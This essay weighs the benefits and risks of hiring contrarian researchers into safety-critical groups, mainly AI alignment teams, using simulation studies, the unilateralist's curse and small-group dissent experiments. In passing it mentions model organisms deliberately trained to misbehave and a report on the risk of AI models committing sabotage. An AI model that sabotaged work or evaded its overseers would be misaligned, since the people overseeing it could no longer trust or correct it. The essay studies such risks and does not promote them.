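# Recruiting contrarian researchers into safety-critical research groups: benefits and risks

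## What recruiting contrarian researchers means and why it carries a tradeoff

A contrarian researcher holds and acts on views that most people in a stated group reject. A safety-critical research group is one whose research errors, or the decisions that rest on them, could cause serious harm that is hard to undo. Such groups work on aircraft controls, medical devices, nuclear reactors and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Each sometimes has to decide whether to hire someone who thinks most of the field is wrong about an important question.

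The AI groups mostly do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Developers find it hard to write down everything they want from a system, so they often train it towards a stand-in, such as the approval of human raters. The system may then learn to win approval without doing the job. Alignment researchers disagree about how dangerous this is and which remedies will work. The field is young and has little settled theory, so a newcomer with an odd idea has a real chance of being right, but could also be wrong for years before anyone showed it.

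Recruiting contrarian researchers carries a tradeoff because someone who does not wait for the majority's approval can notice a problem the majority has missed, but can also carry on when the majority is right. In *Conformity and Dissent*, Cass Sunstein (2002) granted that copying other people is usually sensible, because what they do carries information. But people who copy tend to keep what they know to themselves, so the group never hears it. A dissenter who knows something can supply that missing information, though it is hard in a meeting to tell informed dissent from a confident mistake.

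### Four meanings of "contrarian"

In everyday speech, "contrarian" can describe someone who holds unusual opinions, has an unusual background, readily voices disagreement or has a disagreeable manner. People often conflate these traits, but a person can have any one of them without the others.

A researcher might privately think that her field's favourite method will fail on more capable systems, yet work on it without voicing her doubts and get on well with everyone. She has the unusual opinion but nothing else on the list. A marine biologist who retrains in alignment, reads the standard texts and ends up agreeing with all of them has only the unusual background. He may bring useful techniques, but his colleagues would be unwise to count on him to question their assumptions. He adds less than it seems to the group's idea diversity, meaning the spread of approaches, assumptions and methods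 within it.

A third researcher has ordinary training and ordinary opinions, but is the one who politely points out that the numbers on a slide do not add up. Another might agree with the team leader on every technical question, yet interrupt colleagues and treat each request as an insult. That person would score low on agreeableness, one of the five broad traits that personality psychologists commonly measure.

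These distinctions matter because different traits produce different benefits. A new line of research needs someone with an unusual opinion who will act on it, while an early warning about a mistake needs someone who will speak up, even if their opinions are entirely standard. Rudeness may sometimes come with honesty, and people sometimes forgive it for that reason, but a hiring committee that wants honesty can look for it directly. Honesty is fairly hard to assess, because a CV shows background and an interview shows manners, but willingness to speak up tends to show only when the person has something to lose by it.

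The definition of a contrarian researcher at the start requires both an unusual view and action on it, which excludes the silent doubter and the marine biologist. It sets no condition on temperament or motive, though some other definitions include motive. *Russell Blackford reviews Conformity* describes a distinction from Sunstein's later book *Conformity* between "disclosers", who dissent when they have something relevant to contribute, and "contrarians", who dissent for a financial or psychological reward. The University of Georgia's *Understanding differences in nonconformity* makes a similar distinction between a maverick, who goes their own way whatever others think, and a contrarian, who really likes to be different from everybody else.

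Motive matters because a person who enjoys being different has a reason to drop an idea when it becomes popular and no particular reason to drop it when it turns out to be false. But motives are hard to see from outside, and people with poor motives are sometimes right. It is easier to count a candidate's unpopular views. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares each unpopular view to a bet against the stock market, which takes a lot of research to justify. On that reasoning, a candidate who rejects the consensus on one or two questions may have done the research, while one who rejects it on twenty almost certainly has not.

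### Contrarian compared with whom

A researcher is a contrarian only relative to a group whose majority view they reject, so a contrarian in one group may not be one in another.

Alignment research shows that whether someone is a contrarian depends on whom they are compared with. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Someone who joined an alignment group in those years was defying mainstream computer science but was ordinary among their new colleagues, who had all done the same.

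Even "the field's view" is hard to define. aog, in *aog's Shortform*, describes separate "scenes" among people who worry about AI risk. One puts a high probability on catastrophe and wants to pause or stop AI development, while another concentrates on practical safety techniques. An opinion that is ordinary in one scene could be contrarian in the other. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, also found more opposition to the standard views among AI safety experts than expected.

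The events of late 2026 show how quickly a reference group can shift. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at two leading AI developers doubt whether their companies can safely release their newest models. A few weeks earlier, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, had described elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. An employee who voices such doubts may be brave and may annoy management, but is not a contrarian among colleagues who share them. A safety team that hired this person for a fresh perspective might find that several of its members already had the same perspective.

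A team made up entirely of people who defy their field can still be unanimous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, observed in *Lonely Dissent* that defiance is easy in company and that going first is hard. If a team recruits people because they reject the field's view, and they all reject it for the same reason, nobody on the team is left to dispute their shared belief, even though each of them may have suffered for it elsewhere.

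Discussion can then make matters worse, because like-minded people usually come out of it with a stronger version of what they believed going in. An animal rights activist told Sunstein (2003) that fellow activists arrive at a three-day meeting sensible on Friday and "by Sunday things have gone crazy." Sunstein's *Why Societies Need Dissent* gives three reasons for this shift. People mostly hear arguments for their own side, because those are the arguments the group knows. Agreement from others makes each person more confident, and confident people take more extreme positions. Members who see themselves as keen supporters of the cause also shift a little further to stay ahead of the rest.

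Departures add to the effect. Sunstein points out in *Conformity*, in a passage quoted in Arnold Kling's review for Econlib, that members who dislike a group's direction tend to leave, which makes the group smaller, more uniform and more willing to go to extremes.

The underlying condition is insularity, which means drawing members, ideas and reviewers mostly from one's own circle. Groups have decent reasons for it. Alex Altair, an alignment researcher, told Transformer that a stranger's application requires a lot of vetting that an acquaintance's does not. A shared framework also lets people build on an unusual idea without repeatedly defending its foundations, and aog thinks insular scenes make new intellectual progress more likely. But insularity also leaves fewer people in a position to tell the group it is wrong, a problem some alignment groups have experienced.

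This can reverse a hiring decision, because a candidate whom the profession considers eccentric may agree with the team about everything, while a mainstream candidate may be the only person there who doubts the team's central assumption.

### Being wrong safely

Two further ideas help to separate a useful contrarian from a dangerous one.

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If a researcher makes a hundred claims and gives each an 80% chance of being true, about eighty should turn out true. If only fifty-five do, the researcher is overconfident. A contrarian can spend three years on an approach, say openly that it has a one-in-ten chance of working, and still be perfectly calibrated. A hiring committee should worry about a candidate who gives the same approach a nine-in-ten chance and treats the disagreement of equally well-informed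 colleagues as no evidence that it might fail.

Error correction is how a group finds its mistakes and changes course. It can include replication, outside review and rules about who may stop a decision. Anthropic gave a small example in 2025, when it published a report on the risk that its own AI models might commit sabotage, along with two critical reviews, one from an internal team and one from the independent evaluation group METR. The team that wrote the report largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and published without waiting for consensus.

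A group that is good at catching bad ideas can take more chances on the people it hires. A contrarian can also help catch errors by asking questions that the standard review leaves out. A large part of a hiring committee's job is to guess whether a given contrarian will improve the review process or only add to its work.

### A five-person team

Suppose a company that builds AI systems has a safety team of five researchers. They spend part of the week searching for new safety methods. The rest of the week, they study the company's finished systems and advise its managers on whether each one is safe to release.

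One of the five researchers is leaving, and two equally skilled candidates want the place. The remaining four judge safety in roughly the same way. The conventional candidate agrees with them and would improve their current methods. The contrarian candidate thinks those methods rest on a false assumption and wants to pursue a different research agenda (a problem statement and a programme of work to solve it), which the four expect to fail.

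Real teams do combine these jobs. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the leader of one such team said that it looks for flaws in the reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide about the model. The speaker called this a "second line of defense". The same team does research on "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, or catch misbehaving, so they can study the problem, much as biologists study a disease in mice. A 2026 risk report from Anthropic shows that the reviewing role has continued, since the company gave its internal Stress-Testing Team the text it had removed from the public version.

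The invented team faces a difficulty because its two jobs reward different things. In *Science is a strong-link problem*, published in Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni distinguishes strong-link problems, where the best result decides the outcome, from weak-link problems, where the worst one does. Music is a strong-link problem because listeners play the songs they love and ignore the rest, while food safety is a weak-link problem because one poisonous product can kill people however good the others are. Mastroianni argues that science as a whole resembles music because wrong theories waste time and then mostly fade away, while good ones last.

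The team's search for new methods fits that description well. Nine ideas can fail after some months of work each, and the tenth can still justify the time spent on all of them. Advice on whether to release a system looks much more like food safety. If the team clears a dangerous system, its excellent advice on the previous nine will not undo the harm.

The two jobs also affect each other. A commenter on Mastroianni's essay objected that people rely on a lot of unglamorous research to make practical decisions, and mentioned a doctor who complains about the weak studies behind some common prescriptions. Similarly, if the hypothetical team's search produces a safety method that seems to work but doesn't, the team may later use that method to clear a system for release.

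### The case for each candidate

Supporters of recruiting a contrarian can argue that a fifth person on the existing agenda will probably speed it up a little, while a person on a new agenda might find something the team would otherwise have missed. If the new agenda fails, the team has lost one salary and put up with some frustration.

The team's role in advising on releases also provides an argument for hiring the contrarian. If the team's way of judging safety has a blind spot, the four remaining members and the conventional candidate all share it. Five signatures on a report would then be worth little more than one, because all five people would make the same mistake. Sunstein similarly told the Los Angeles Review of Books that a company benefits when its employees speak up about a policy that they sense is leading it down the wrong path. The contrarian also cannot do much damage alone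 if the team decides by majority, since four people can outvote one.

The case against recruiting contrarians starts with the low odds that any one of them will improve on the consensus. *Disciplined iconoclasm* concedes that the consensus is wrong all the time, but so is the stock market, and very few investors beat it. The group therefore has to judge whether a particular recruit can correct mistakes that existing checks would miss "without introducing even more error". Extra error does little harm in the search, but it may do more in release advice, even with a majority vote, because a persistent and very confident colleague can persuade others or wear them down. Arguments about first principles also take time that the team may need for testing. And if the contrarian does well and then recruits friends who share the same belief, the team could replace one blind spot with another.

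The risk depends on the direction of the contrarian's disagreement. If the candidate thinks the field worries too much, a mistake could put a dangerous system into use. If the candidate thinks it worries too little, a mistake is more likely to hold back a safe system. That costs money and delays the system's benefits, but managers can usually reverse the decision. Managers may also stop listening after too many false alarms.

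The four meanings of "contrarian" also give the conventional candidate's supporters a good reply to the blind-spot argument. A researcher with conventional opinions can still readily challenge weak evidence. Such a researcher could catch many of the errors that matter for release, with less risk of adding new ones, but would be much less likely than a contrarian to catch an error that the whole field shares.

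Much of this dispute is about facts. The argument from search depends on how often ideas that a field rejected later proved useful, and that count has to include forgotten failures as well as famous successes. It also depends on how large the benefit of a rare success is compared with the harm from a bad release, which simple mathematical models can help to work out. Evidence that sincere dissenters improve a group's decisions would support the blind-spot argument. But that argument would be much weaker if a colleague assigned to argue the other side did just as well, since the conventional candidate could take that job.

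To test whether contrarians are overconfident, the team needs scored predictions from people with unusual views. Studies of working teams can help show whether contrarians are disruptive, provided the studies separate disagreement about the work from personal hostility. Organisations that have had serious accidents can show whether somebody saw the danger, whether that person spoke up, and what happened next. For each of the two candidates, the team should also ask for a list of dated predictions with a stated confidence beside each one, and an account of the last time the candidate gave up a cherished idea because the results went against it. Either would reveal more than a reputation for independent thinking.

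## Mathematical models of unconventional researchers and costly errors

Philosophers of science have used computer programs to simulate researchers who follow simple rules, then changed the rules to see what happens. This lets them compare the same group with and without a contrarian, which a hiring committee cannot do. The simulations can show that an argument for contrarians depends on an unnoticed assumption, but not how often real groups meet that assumption.

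Most of these models describe the search for ideas, where failure only wastes time. Simpler probability theory applies to decisions in which one mistaken person can do harm.

### Two hills on a grid

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a research topic as a landscape on a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for one approach to the topic, meaning a particular combination of research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Neighbouring squares are similar approaches, and the height of a square is the scientific significance of what a researcher would learn there. Most of the map is flat and has no scientific significance, but two smooth hills rise from it, one slightly higher than the other. A researcher who walks off one side of the map comes back on at the opposite side.

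The researchers start at random places on the flat ground and cannot see the hills. On each turn they move according to one of three rules.

Independent searchers, whom Weisberg and Muldoon call "controls", ignore everyone else. They keep walking forward while the ground rises. If it falls, they step back and try a new random direction. On level ground, they occasionally change direction.

Followers check whether anyone has visited any of the eight squares around them. If a visited square is higher than their own, they move to it. Otherwise they try an unvisited one, or stop if there is none.

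Mavericks look at the same eight squares but prefer the ones nobody has visited. They keep moving to unvisited squares as long as their height does not drop, and turn back when it does.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs and took 80 turns on average. Ten independent searchers found both in 95% of runs, but their successful runs took about 6,000 turns on average. Ten followers never found both peaks, and even 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured epistemic progress, the share of the two hills each group had visited. Four hundred mavericks covered 90% of the hills within 200 turns, while 400 followers had covered only 17% after 1,000.

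Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed mavericks with followers. Adding ten mavericks to a group of 400 followers raised the followers' progress from 17% to 28%, a gain of 11 percentage points. Adding ten to a group of 100 followers raised it by only 8 points. If the mavericks had only been adding their own discoveries, the gain should have been about the same in both groups, so Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks also help followers get unstuck. Because unconventional work probably costs more, they reasoned, the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

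The program behind this result had a mistake in it, which matters because a hiring committee could easily read the result as advice to add one contrarian to four conventional colleagues.

### The followers who paced back and forth

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the original code and found that it did not match the published rules. Under those rules, followers moved to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the code also let them move to one of equal height. A lone follower on flat ground would therefore take one step, return to the square it had just left because that square counted as visited, and repeat this indefinitely. Most of the followers in the original simulations spent their time moving back and forth between two squares, so it is not surprising that the mavericks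 outperformed them.

The code also slowed down the independent searchers, who stood still 98% of the time on level ground.

When Alexander and colleagues fixed both errors, groups of ten independent searchers found both peaks in every run, compared with 79% of runs for ten followers and 75% for ten mavericks. In groups of 100, independent searchers had covered 67% of the hills after 200 turns, mavericks 37% and followers 23%.

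Alexander and colleagues also counted the discoveries of mavericks and followers separately, which Weisberg and Muldoon had not done. A hundred followers without mavericks covered 23% of the hills in 1,000 turns. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers covered 21%. All of the group's improvement came from the mavericks' discoveries, and the followers seem to have hindered the mavericks slightly.

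*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2018) rebuilt the model in another programming language and confirmed how much depended on that one comparison. Changing "greater than or equal to" to "greater than" made followers about ten times more efficient, though mavericks still did better. The paper maintains that mavericks lead followers to better parts of the landscape, but it measured the progress of the whole group, which cannot show who made the discoveries. The separate count is therefore the better test.

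One fairly modest conclusion still holds, which is that researchers who avoid ground others have covered see more of the landscape than researchers who copy. The original model no longer supports the claim that mavericks outperform people who simply make up their own minds, or that they make their colleagues more productive. On this evidence, a team should value a contrarian for what they might find, and should not count on them to make the other four members more productive.

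Even the modest conclusion depends on the landscape the model assumes. Alexander and colleagues tested more rugged landscapes, in which the value of one belief depends on which other beliefs a researcher holds. When those dependencies were random, it made no difference whether researchers copied each other's improvements, because a change that helps someone with one set of beliefs may not help someone with another. Nobody knows in advance which kind of landscape a real research topic has.

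They also raised a problem that matters more for safety work. In the original model, everyone who visits a square reads its height correctly. If researchers sometimes made mistakes, mavericks could miss a peak for a very long time because an earlier visitor had wrongly reported finding nothing there. A researcher who avoids what others have already studied does not replicate their results, and a safety team needs somebody to do that.

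### Explorers and the people who come after them

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, thought the followers were implausible for a different reason. Real scientists may like to stay close to a colleague's successful work, but they usually want to add something to it rather than repeat it exactly.

Thoma's simulated researchers therefore all avoid duplication where they can. Explorers move toward approaches as different as possible from everyone else's. Extractors choose an untried approach as close as possible to the best one that others have found nearby. Thoma also varied how far the researchers could see and move, since real scientists can read about work some distance from their own and sometimes switch to it.

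The results depended heavily on how far researchers could reach. In the 2013 draft of this work, *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, groups of 40 researchers who could reach only neighbouring squares did best early on if they were all explorers. After 150 rounds, all-explorer groups had found 67% of the total significance on the map, compared with 60% for evenly mixed groups and 30% for all-extractor groups.

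When researchers could see and move up to ten squares, mixed groups did better than groups of one type. After 50 rounds, a group with 40% explorers had found 42% of the significance, compared with 25% for a group of only extractors and 20% for a group of only explorers. The explorers located hills and moved on, and the extractors then searched those hills thoroughly. At short range this had failed because extractors could not cross the trails of used squares that explorers left behind. Thoma suspected that the flat grid caused this blocking and that it would not happen in real science.

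Unlimited range was worse again. Extractors who could see the whole map all crowded onto one hill and neglected the other.

In Thoma's explanation, the benefit of a mixed group depends on colleagues who can understand what the explorer has found and are willing to change what they work on. The hypothetical safety team can check for this before it hires the contrarian. If the other four know only their own methods and do not intend to switch, they will not follow up on what the contrarian finds.

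The model also suggests that a manager who compared the five researchers by results per year might well dismiss the explorer who had shown the others where to look. At medium range, explorers did better than extractors for a short time, but then their average discovery became less significant, even though the group needed them. Thoma suggested that extra rewards for novelty, such as prestige and grants, may help keep explorers in science.

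### Giving up on the right answer

In the landscape model, a researcher who reaches a good approach knows that it is good. In practice the evidence is noisy, so a group can try the right idea, get poor results by chance and drop it.

Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) simulates scientists who choose between two options, such as two medical treatments, one of which works slightly better. Each scientist tests only the treatment that currently seems better to them, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

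Zollman found that thinly connected communities reached the truth more often than fully connected ones, but took longer. If the better treatment does badly in the first few trials and everyone sees everyone's results, the whole community may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If the scientists form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, news of the early failures spreads slowly, so somebody is usually still testing the better treatment when its results improve.

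In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that stubbornness can also keep a scientific community from settling on a theory too early. Scientists who start with strong opinions keep testing their favoured theory through a run of poor results, even in a fully connected community. But disagreement helps only if it eventually ends, and a community that is both stubborn and thinly connected does badly because its disagreement goes on for too long.

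This is probably the best theoretical argument for a contrarian who will not give up easily, but it applies to only some problems. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with many different settings. Limiting communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, which in this model means a small community, few observations in each round and two options that are almost equally good. When the evidence was clearer, it mostly slowed people down.

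Alignment research groups are small and their results are often ambiguous, so they could plausibly fall in the difficult region. Nobody has measured whether a real team does, though, and a team should be slow to restrict communication based on an effect that disappears when the data improve.

Social pressure can also make a group abandon a good option, even when its members have seen the evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a wish to fit in to a model much like Zollman's. Each scientist gives an option a score, which is its estimated success rate plus a bonus or penalty for conformity:

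score of A = estimated success rate of A + k × (neighbours who chose A − neighbours who chose B)

k measures how much the scientist cares about matching the neighbours. In the main simulations, ten scientists chose between options that succeeded 50% and 55% of the time. If k is 0.1, one extra neighbour on one side makes the two scores differ by 0.2, four times the real difference between the options' success rates.

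The community ended up choosing the better option in 96% of runs when k was close to zero, but in only 55% when k was 0.1, barely better than chance. More options made the results worse. With five options and strong conformity, communities found the best one 19% of the time, compared with more than 88% when nobody cared about fitting in. Conformity did less damage when the better option was much better, because even people who wanted to fit in were then willing to go against the majority.

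In some runs of the model, scientists knew which option was better and still chose the worse one. Weatherall and O'Connor describe a tightly knit group with a single link to a second group that has adopted the better option. The person with that link learns from the outsiders which option is better but keeps doing what their own colleagues do. Since the other members see only the results of what people try, they never learn that the other option is better.

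That person has the right opinion but, much like the silent doubter, does not help the group. The simulation supports recruiting people who act on what they believe. It equally supports reducing the social penalty for disagreement among existing members, which may be cheaper. Weatherall and O'Connor did not simulate a lone nonconformist in a group of conformists, so the model does not show how much one such recruit would help.

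### Finding the truth and recognising it

A group also has to recognise a good idea when it finds one. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, simulated a community whose consensus is always one of 14 statistical models, one of which is true. At each step, a randomly chosen scientist proposes a model and compares it with the consensus using new data. The better-scoring model becomes the consensus.

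The community contains four types of scientist. Theory testers propose small changes to the consensus. Boundary testers add complications to it to see whether it holds under more conditions. Replicators repeat the previous experiment with new data. Mavericks ignore the consensus and pick any of the 14 models at random. Unlike Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks, they do not avoid earlier work, so they can easily propose something that a colleague has already tried.

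Communities in which 99% of the scientists were mavericks found the true model fastest. Communities of boundary testers were extremely slow, taking almost 1,600 steps on average. But the mavericks' results had low reproducibility. Repeating the same comparison often favored a different model, because random proposals are usually wrong and, when two models fit about equally well, either can come out ahead.

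Across all the simulations, reproducibility had practically no correlation with the time a community spent at the true model. The boundary testers' results were almost perfectly reproducible, yet they spent little time at the true model because they kept comparing wrong models that were easy to tell apart. A safety team might still be wary of mavericks, since it wouldn't want to release an AI system based on a result that fails to replicate, but colleagues who always confirm each other's findings may just be asking the same narrow question.

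A community with equal numbers of all four types of researcher did best overall. It was not the best on every measure, but it always beat the worst of the specialised communities, and its performance varied little. Devezer and colleagues compared this mix to a diversified investment portfolio.

A version of the simulation without replicators weakens the case for hiring mavericks in particular. Every scientist in it occasionally proposed something out of character, and all the communities found the truth within about three to six steps when the data were clear. Devezer and colleagues accepted that a community may not need mavericks if it has some other way to reach any model from any other. They also warned that their simulated scientists have no memory, which may exaggerate the value of random proposals. A real team might achieve something similar by having each conventional researcher spend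 a month a year on an idea they consider unlikely.

Mavericks and boundary testers in that model compare ideas on fresh data. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, instead asked what happens when researchers judge theories by how well they fit the data the community already has. They ran 2,301 simulations of 20 to 200 scientists each. The simulated world contains patches of regularity surrounded by noise. Each scientist runs experiments and builds a theory, which is a small neural network meant to predict the results. Scientists with poor theories can copy parts of other scientists' theories.

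Louis and Dubova measured each theory's perceived and actual quality. Perceived quality is how well a theory fits the data that scientists have collected. Actual quality is how well it predicts the world, including parts that nobody has sampled. Perceived quality was generally higher than actual quality, even when scientists didn't copy each other, and the gap grew as the world became more complex.

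They then varied how strongly scientists preferred to copy the theories that looked most successful. A strong preference widened the gap between perceived and actual quality. It also narrowed the search. Scientists working on the same phenomena made much more similar predictions in the quarter of simulations with the strongest preference than in the quarter with the weakest.

In the simulation, copying apparent success improved the actual quality of the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36), lowered that of the best quarter (−0.57), and hardly changed the average (−0.05). Copying made scientists more alike, which left fewer very bad theories but also fewer breakthroughs. The simulation does not show that copying success makes a typical scientist much worse.

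On balance, copying the method that looks most successful hurts the team's search for new methods but may improve its release advice. However, copying also makes the team's estimates of how good its theories are less accurate, and release decisions depend on those estimates. A contrarian who refuses to copy could help with both jobs, provided that the refusal leads to a test on data the team has not already used.

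Louis and Dubova also used a computer search to find the habits that would make the community's theories look as successful as possible. In all six environments they tried, the search selected strong copying of apparent success and the most complex theories allowed, which fit noise more easily than simple ones. A group that promotes people for apparent success may drift toward the same habits without anyone intending it.

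### When one person can act alone

None of these simulated researchers can hurt anybody. The worst that can happen is that the community believes something false.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) considered more dangerous situations in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

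Bostrom and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises even when everyone in a group means well. If each member can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one of them overestimates the benefits enough to do so.

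To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that the five members of the safety team discover a way to strip the safeguards from an AI system, and that any of them could publish it. On a scale where zero means no net effect, the true value of publishing is −1. Each member's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A member favours publication if their estimate is above zero.

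A member favours this harmful action only if they overestimate its value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. Each member therefore has an 84% chance of judging it correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. This leaves about a 58% chance that at least one of them favours publication, which is enough for it to go ahead.

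If the team votes and publishes only when at least three of its five members agree, the chance of publishing falls to 3%. The voting rule makes this harmful outcome about nineteen times less likely, even though the members' judgement is just as fallible as before.

Suppose that the new recruit is instead a contrarian with less reliable judgement, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. This person would favour the harmful action 31% of the time. The chance that at least one member favours it rises from 58% to 65%, and the chance that a majority does rises from 3% to 5%. Letting any member act alone is a far bigger danger than hiring the contrarian, and that danger would exist even if the team hired the conventional candidate.

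A team could respond by requiring all five members to agree. That almost eliminates harmful actions, but it also lets any one member block a good action. If publishing a different discovery has a true value of +1, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly opposing it, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

| Who must agree | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead: five equal judges | Harmful action goes ahead: one erratic judge | Good action (+1) blocked: five equal judges | Good action blocked: one erratic judge |
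|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | 65% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| All five | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 58% | 65% |

The figures favoring majority voting assume that members make mistakes independently, but the four existing members think alike about safety. In the extreme case, all four make the same errors and vote as a block, which supports the harmful action 16% of the time. Four votes are a majority, so the risk is 16% whether the team hires either candidate or leaves the post empty.

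In that case a contrarian helps only if they have more power than a single vote. If the action needs the support of both the block and the contrarian, and their errors are independent, the harmful action goes ahead only 5% of the time, even with the erratic contrarian. But the team also rejects the good action 42% of the time, up from 16%. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, this veto is worth having when taking a harmful action is more than about 2.4 times as bad as missing a good one. That condition is easy to meet for errors that could cause serious and lasting harm, but probably not for minor decisions such as which conference to attend.

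By the same arithmetic, the team's risk depends on the direction of a contrarian's disagreement. A recruit with ordinary random errors who consistently overestimates the value of publishing by 1 favours the harmful action half the time. If anyone can act alone, this recruit raises the team's risk from 58% to 75%, whereas one who consistently underestimates the value by the same amount lowers it from 58% to 51%.

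Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in such situations follow a "principle of conformity" and give some weight to the rest of the group's views before acting alone. They could share their evidence first, or agree to be bound by a vote. Someone who knows about the curse could also require a larger apparent benefit before acting alone. In the example, if each of the five equal judges acted alone only when publication looked better than about +0.8, the risk of the harmful action would fall from 58% back to 16%. The good action would still go ahead more than 98% of the time.

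This is compatible with Weatherall and O'Connor's finding that too much conformity hurt their simulated scientists, because those scientists needed to keep testing different options and a failed test did no lasting damage. A researcher can hold an unpopular view, spend years testing it and still accept the group's decision about publishing a dangerous result. In an interview, the team could ask a contrarian candidate about a time when colleagues outvoted them and what they did afterwards.

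### What the models leave out

Weisberg and Muldoon's model leaves out the time and money that different kinds of research require. Every searcher moves on every turn, and visiting an unfamiliar square takes no longer than visiting a familiar one. A real contrarian may need new equipment and years of preparation, while a conventional recruit can borrow a colleague's code. Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledged this when they recommended only a few mavericks, but they could not say how many because the model didn't include these differences. Some of their simulated communities also had 400 or more members, whereas a team of five that hires one contrarian risks a fifth of its posts on that choice.

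The landscape models also assume that researchers with the same evidence agree about how good each approach is. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that real scientists may study the same approaches and still disagree about their value. This is a serious omission here because alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as progress, and a contrarian may see no value in an approach that the rest of the team rates highly.

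The search itself also does no harm in the model, because a simulated researcher only visits a square, learns its height and moves on. But some real safety research involves training AI models to misbehave or finding ways round safeguards, and an unusual agenda could produce something dangerous long before anyone votes on publishing it. In principle, it would be simple to add this risk to the landscape by making some squares cause damage when a researcher visits them. Mavericks would presumably cause more damage than followers, because they visit more new squares.

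Finally, the simulated researchers have no personalities, so a maverick cannot interrupt a meeting or make a colleague want to resign. The judges in the publication example also vote without trying to persuade each other, and persuasion can undo much of the protection that a majority vote provides. Suppose the erratic contrarian is so forceful that two of the other four judges always vote the same way as the contrarian. Those three votes form a majority, so the chance that the team approves the harmful action rises from 5% to 31%, the same as if the contrarian decided alone.

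## Experiments on real and staged dissent in small groups

Psychologists have studied what happens when real people argue by giving small groups a decision to make and varying who disagrees. Simulations can't show this because simulated researchers follow fixed rules and never argue with each other.

Experiments on real and staged dissent help show whether a safety team could get the benefit of a contrarian researcher by hiring a conventional candidate and asking that person to argue against its plans.

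A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's preference, whatever they themselves believe. Authentic dissent is disagreement voiced by someone who believes it. The Catholic Church has tried both, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In 1587 it began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint. It dropped the traditional position in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who sincerely believed she was a fraud, and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

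### The same words from a sincere and an assigned dissenter

Nemeth began a first comparison of real and staged dissent in 1998. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing one of eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from trying the case out beforehand that people would start low, and every participant began below $150,000.

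The experimenters had written all the messages that participants thought came from the rest of the group. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others agreed with them. The remaining member, person B, either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in participants' reactions had to come from what they believed about B.

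Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases, and noted whether each person had considered both sides. People who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most original thoughts and considered both sides fairly, while those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their first opinion. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?*, the sincere dissenter was also better at changing people's minds directly.

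This result is a problem for anyone who appoints a devil's advocate to make a group doubt itself. Nemeth suggests that listeners engage less with a role-player because they can't persuade someone playing a part to change position. They may also feel that their opinion has passed a test once they have answered the staged objections. But the comparison Nemeth describes is between an assigned dissenter and a sincere one, so it is weaker evidence that a group would be better off with no criticism at all.

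The devil's advocate may have failed because nobody knew what B really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first kind privately disagreed with the assigned position and that the second privately agreed with it, but did not know what the third believed. In all four conditions, the dissenter was an accomplice of the experimenters who typed the same script over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could.

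The authentic dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates did, and the three did not differ from each other. One devil's advocate believed the position they argued, and the group knew this. That person differed from the authentic dissenter only because the experimenter had asked them to argue it, yet they did no better than a devil's advocate who was pretending.

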